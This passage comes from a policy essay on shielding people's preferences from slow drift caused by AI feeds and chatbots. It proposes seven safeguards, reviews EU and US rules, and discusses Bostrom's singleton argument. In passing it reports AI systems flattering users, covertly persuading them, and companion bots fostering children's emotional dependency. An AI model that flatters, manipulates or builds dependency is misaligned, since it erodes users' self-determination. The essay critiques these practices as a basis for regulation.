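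Nobody has shown that these features reliably preserve a community. Communities that had them and vanished anyway left fewer records, and nobody has systematically compared them with the communities that survived. The features can also conflict, because the more completely a community controls its children's upbringing, the fewer independent influences reach them. The Amish ease this conflict a little by having many districts with different rules. Someone who finds one too strict can sometimes join a more permissive one nearby, although the stricter groups may shun them for it.

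## What robust protection would require

If satisfying people's current preferences does not protect their self-determination, they need some other protection. It must work against slow, unintended change, because much domestication happened that way and because few people complain about such change. The evidence on selection, persuasion and institutions suggests seven conditions for this protection.

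1. The pressure on people's traits and preferences stays within a limit of strength.
2. The people affected can see its direction and contest it.
3. Habits, tastes and institutions that the pressure does not favour survive somewhere.
4. People can afford to leave.
5. Someone monitors slow change against a comparison group that the system has not reached.
6. Someone has the power to reverse the change.
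7. The safeguards do not rest only on approval that the system can itself shape.

### Why each condition is needed

A limit on strength cannot make people safe by itself, since very weak selection was enough to transform maize. It gives them time to respond. If a preference drifts at a steady rate and nobody acts until a monitor detects the drift, then:

change before correction = smallest change the monitor can detect + yearly drift × years needed to act

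Suppose a monitor compares 5,000 users with 5,000 people who have never used the system, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If users drift by 0.12 standard deviations a year and a remedy takes two years to agree and enforce, they will have changed by about 0.3 standard deviations before it takes effect. If they drift by 0.02 a year, they will have changed by about 0.1. Surveying ten times as many people would only reduce the 0.3 to 0.26, so when drift is fast, a faster remedy helps more than a larger survey.

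The limit should apply to measured change in people, even though a cap on how much a feed may rearrange posts would be easier to enforce. On X, the amount of rearranging was a poor predictor of how much readers' views changed.

People cannot object to a pressure they don't know about, so the direction in which a system pushes them has to be visible. Companies would need to publish both the score the system optimizes and the results, such as which kinds of posts, replies and users gained most over the past year. The score alone can leave out side effects, just as an egg farmer who announced that he bred from the best layers would not have told anyone that he was also breeding aggressive hens. To contest the direction, people also need someone who has to answer them, as the leaders of an Amish district do when members review the district's rules.

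Variety gives people something to return to if a change turns out badly. It includes people who still have the old habit, the businesses that serve them, and the records from which others could relearn it. The sources of variety must also be independent of each other, since ten assistants built on one model preserve little of it.

Exit protects the person who leaves, and a credible threat to leave can also protect those who stay by restraining the company. But exit depends on the other conditions. For example, leaving a messaging app is much harder if none of the user's friends use another one.

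Slow changes in preferences are easier to detect by waiting longer than by surveying more people. If a preference drifts by 0.01 standard deviations a month, a survey after one month needs about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drift. After a year, 1,100 in each would be enough. The difficulty is keeping the comparison group unexposed for that long, since the comparison is impossible once everyone has used the system. The simplest way to do this is to release a new system in randomly chosen regions first, which also helps when habits spread between neighbours.

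The power to reverse a change must cover the effects that remain after a system is turned off. People on X kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to, so a regulator who ordered the algorithm off would have left much of its effect in place. Reversal might also require offering users their old list of accounts, or paying to reopen a service that closed when its customers left.

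Approval is an unreliable safeguard on its own because a system can win it by changing the people who give it. OpenAI released its flattering update partly because users in a trial liked it. Ratings, renewals and even votes can have this weakness. Designers can change what a system is trained to maximize, but someone still has to judge the result. One option is to set standards before people are exposed to the system and give members of the comparison group a say in whether it meets them. Outside influences shape the standards and the comparison group too, and a standard set in advance may be wrong, so users' approval should still count for something.

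### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a direct ban on preference shaping. Article 5 bans AI systems that harmfully distort behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The penalties have applied since that August, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The EU amended the Act in June 2026. The amendments postpone some obligations and ban "nudifier" apps but keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

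Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what a regulator must show for the ban to apply. The system has to use one of the listed techniques, and the technique has to materially distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour has to cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

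In some respects the ban reaches further than its wording suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, and it covers subliminal influence on values and opinions as well as on decisions. Cumulative effects, duration and reversibility bear on whether a harm is significant. A regulator could therefore try to use the ban against slow change.

Such a case would be hard to win. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a provider can escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and it took appropriate preventive measures, and the ban applies only if the effect on individuals is material and significant in each case. A covertly persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point over eight weeks. At that rate, half a million of 50 million users would change their answers, but nobody could identify them, let alone show that any of them had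 suffered significant harm.

The guidelines also give examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm. In Arthur Cox's summary, these include companion systems designed to make users more engaged, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices, and systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The smoking example is revealing. A hidden influence of that kind fails Colburn's test of autonomy however good its results, so the ban protects people from harm more than it protects their self-determination. (The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.)

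A separate ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and loneliness alone is not listed.

### Feeds without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the non-profiled feed once they chose it, because the apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

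This is an easy form of exit, but it leaves the pressure in place for everyone who does not take it. A feed without profiling can still rank posts by overall popularity, which favours whatever attracts the most clicks. The trial on X also suggests that switching late does little to undo the feed's effect on people's views.

The Act's rules on risk may matter more in the long run. The largest platforms must assess each year whether their systems endanger fundamental rights, public debate or mental well-being, and approved researchers can request their data. But platforms don't have to keep a comparison group of unexposed users, and without one the data may not show what the platform caused. DSA Observatory (2026) argues that the Act's scope and enforcement are insufficient to address harmful design, which it attributes to business models that depend on engagement.

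### Proposals on addictive design

Two European Commission proposals, neither of which was law at the start of December 2026, would go further. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer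 Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of existing law. The clarification is important for feeds because they make money from attention even when nobody buys anything.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, as well as certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that companies would mostly only have to provide an off switch. The Commission had considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

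An off switch leaves the burden on the people least likely to use it. The focus on excessive use is also too narrow to cover gradual influence. A feed could change what someone admires or fears with only twenty minutes of use a day, which no court would call compulsive.

### Companions and chatbots

The other proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would set a minimum age for social media and regulate chatbots that minors can use. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 per cent used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, though parents estimated 26 per cent. Among children of that age who used generative AI, 14 per cent said they confided in it.

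Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees this as a shift from regulating what a chatbot says to regulating what the relationship becomes. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them back tomorrow. Each message looks harmless, but after months of them the child may rely on the chatbot instead of friends.

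This rule suits slow change better than the others considered here. Most providers would have to keep monitoring risks after release, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt. A chatbot could not, by default, reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, which would limit how well it could tailor its approach. The rule makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot that couldn't use an earlier conversation about suicide could miss a warning sign.

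The word "dependencies" is the weak point. Roeingh notes that the line between dependency and ordinary attachment is unclear, and that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can produce the behaviour in question. A chatbot could also change a child's ambitions or political views without making the child dependent on it. The protection would also end at adulthood, when many people's values are still changing.

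Two early state laws in the United States are narrower. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. California's, in force since January 2026, requires similar protocols on suicide, lets injured users sue, and makes services remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed the restriction.

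These laws address emergencies and deception about what the user is talking to. A Californian teenager who talked to an AI companion for 40 minutes every night would spend more than 240 hours with it in a year and never reach the three-hour reminder.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law offers a broader principle, freedom of thought. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars governments from restricting it, even in an emergency. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom includes protection against impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to mental integrity. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator.

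An absolute right to freedom of thought has to be narrow, because a broad one would prohibit ordinary influence such as teaching. Its scope depends on which influence counts as "impermissible", and the law has no settled test for that. Such rights also mainly bind states, and they work best when both the victim and the act are identifiable. Someone whose tastes have drifted over five years of scrolling would struggle to show that they are a victim or to point to a specific act. Freedom of thought is therefore more useful as a reason to pass specific rules than as a remedy people could use on their own.

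| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Conditions it serves | Slow, unintended shaping it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Limit on strength, for severe cases | Small shifts with no provable harm to anyone in particular |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Exit, visible direction, some monitoring | Effects on people who stay, and effects that outlast the feed |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Exit, limit on strength | Change without deception or excessive use |
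| KIDS Act | Proposal | Limit on strength, monitoring | Adults, and changes other than dependence |
| New York and California companion laws | In force | Visible warnings | Almost all of it |
| Freedom of thought | In force, mainly against states | A safeguard that does not rest on approval | Drift with no clear author or victim |

None of these rules preserves variety, and none requires an unexposed comparison group.

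### Groups that protect themselves

A country that adopted all seven conditions might fall behind countries that adopted none. Bostrom (2004) considers extreme versions of this problem in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one scenario, people who have copied their minds into computers buy specialized software for more and more skills, until the most competitive entities are no longer conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but work without pause, and humour, love and play disappear because they aren't profitable.

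1. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest, which may not be what people value.
2. If only some groups protect what they value and this slows them down, the others will come to dominate.
3. Preventing such competitors from ever arising might require a completely static society, which Bostrom calls a "fossilized world".
4. The better remedy is to change what pays, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidizing valued ways of life.
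5. A single country that did this would become less productive and lose to rivals that did not, so selection would start again between countries.
6. Only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could therefore keep control of evolution.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out the bad scenarios, not that they are likely. He also explains why markets would not solve the problem. Stronger competitors might rob the rest or get laws passed in their own favour. People's values might change. And everyone might want valued ways of life to survive but leave others to pay for them.

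The fifth step is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that protection makes a group less competitive. Protection can sometimes make a group more competitive. Muir's hens laid more eggs once breeding stopped favouring birds that harmed their cagemates, and a country that curbed an online feed that wasted its citizens' time might likewise become more productive. The Amish have multiplied from a few thousand in 1900 while turning down technologies that their neighbours adopted.

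Where protection does put a group at a disadvantage, its survival can depend on movement between groups. Suppose protected and unprotected groups each start with half the population, and the protected grow by 1 per cent a year and the unprotected by 3 per cent. After a century the protected make up about 12 per cent. But if 1 per cent of people in unprotected groups switch to protected ones each year, the protected share stays at about half indefinitely. Switching in the other direction would speed up the decline. A protected group that people want to join can survive a large disadvantage, as long as its rivals don't take what it has by force.

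Even in the first case, the protected groups are larger after a century than they were at the start. Bostrom still regards a shrinking share as a disaster, because resources that people could have put to better use are wasted. That follows if the aim is to create as much value as possible in the future, but for a group that wants to govern its own development, a small share that it can defend may be enough.

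The obvious objection to a singleton is that it concentrates power. By definition it has no outside rival, so nobody can leave it, compare its people with those beyond its reach, or recover from elsewhere a way of life it has lost. It would solve the problem of competition but remove exit, and perhaps monitoring and variety too, at the level where they matter most. Bostrom says a stable singleton must allow no internal challenge to its constitution, so its values could also become permanent. He counts a world dictatorship as a possible singleton and thinks better surveillance could help bring one about.

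Bostrom replies that a singleton could be minimal, or could permit experiments and step in only if one went wrong. He even counts a widely shared moral code as a singleton, if it included ways to sustain and enforce itself. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. But this definition is so broad that almost any coordination that works would qualify, which makes the sixth step much less informative. It also doesn't ensure that a singleton would be good, and a bad one would be very hard to remove.

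Narrower coordination carries less risk. Countries could agree to limit a few pressures that all of them would prefer to avoid, such as those from AI companions designed to make children dependent, and have the agreement expire unless they renewed it. A large market can also change what is profitable elsewhere without governing other countries, as the EU does when it sets conditions for selling to its 450 million people. Such measures would leave room for correcting mistakes, which matters more while nobody knows which traits people will need in the future, but they would not control evolution permanently.

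### The right to be changed

Rules that protect people from influence can treat them as unable to judge for themselves. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It notes that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and argues that a rule against "excessive" use could cover any engaging medium, from books to television.

The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the case for the seven conditions does not depend on anyone being ill. The conditions require only that people can find out what a system rewards, do something about it, and go back to how things were before. A regulator could enforce them without deciding how much television is too much.

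Defaults are a milder form of paternalism than bans, since anyone who wants endless scrolling can turn it on. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features, though people who answer consultations are not typical of the public. No default is neutral, but one advantage of starting with the feature off is that people who later turn it on know what life was like without it.

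Some people want a system to change them. The adults who signed up for personality coaching from a chatbot were exercising self-determination, and a rule that stopped them would have reduced it. The case is harder when the system itself produced the wish to change. A waiting period away from the system would help there, because a person's own wish should last a few weeks, while an induced one may fade. The wait would be a minor nuisance for most people, so it makes sense only for large changes that are hard to reverse.

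This kind of consent still has two limits. Children cannot yet give it, and when enough adults choose the same change, they can remove an option for everyone else, as the headline readers did with long articles. The second limit is a reason to preserve the option, perhaps with public money, rather than to forbid people to change.

### What refuges cost

People in refuges go without some of the benefits that others have. Suppose that 5 per cent of a population stays outside an AI-mediated environment, and that doing so costs each of them a tenth of their income. If incomes were otherwise equal, the loss would be half of 1 per cent of total income. Shared across the whole population, that would resemble an insurance premium, but if the people in the refuge had to bear it alone, many would leave. US maize growers had the same reason not to plant their refuges.

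The wider population should pay for refuges from optimizing systems, since it gets most of the benefit. Refuges can also serve as comparison groups for monitoring. However, nobody should have to live in one, and volunteers will differ from everyone else, which makes the comparison less reliable. Randomly assigning regions or schools for a limited time gives better evidence, but long-lasting voluntary communities do more to preserve skills, so a society would probably need both.

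Protecting human agency can do too much harm. If an AI system detected cancers that doctors missed, keeping patients away from it to preserve doctors' ability to diagnose without it would lead to deaths. It would be better to let everyone use the system and pay some doctors to keep practising without it on cases that the system also checks.

### Which conditions matter most

One way to rank the conditions is by how many others stop working when each is missing, and whether anyone could repair the loss later.

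| Rank | Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserved variety | Reversal and exit have nowhere to lead, and monitoring loses its comparison group |
| 2 | Safeguards beyond approval | People may vote or click away every other protection |
| 3 | Monitoring | Slow change goes unnoticed, so nobody uses the power to reverse it |
| 4 | Power to reverse | People can watch the change but not stop it |
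| 5 | Visible, contestable direction | Objections come late, after monitoring has found the effects |
| 6 | Limit on strength | The other conditions have less time to work |
| 7 | Affordable exit | Individuals are trapped, and companies have less reason to listen |

Preserving human variety is the first priority because its loss can be permanent. A legislature can within a few years create a regulator or a right to leave, but it cannot recreate a skill that nobody still has or ever recorded. Safeguards that do not depend on people's approval are the second priority, because a population that has come to like the pressure from optimizing systems may see no reason to keep any other protection.

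The case for ranking monitoring above reversal is less clear-cut. Monitoring ranks higher because a democracy that discovers a problem can often find the power to act, as New York's parents did over AI in schools, whereas power without evidence may go unused or be used on the wrong problem. This reasoning is weaker where companies are more powerful than the governments that regulate them.

A limit on how strongly a system can influence people ranks low only while change is slow. If a system could shift people by half a standard deviation in a few months, the damage would be done before a monitor reported or a legislature met, and the limit would rank second. Exit ranks last because the people who have changed most are the least likely to leave, so it does the least for a population. For one person stuck with an AI companion or an employer's system today, though, exit may well be the most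 valuable of the seven protections.
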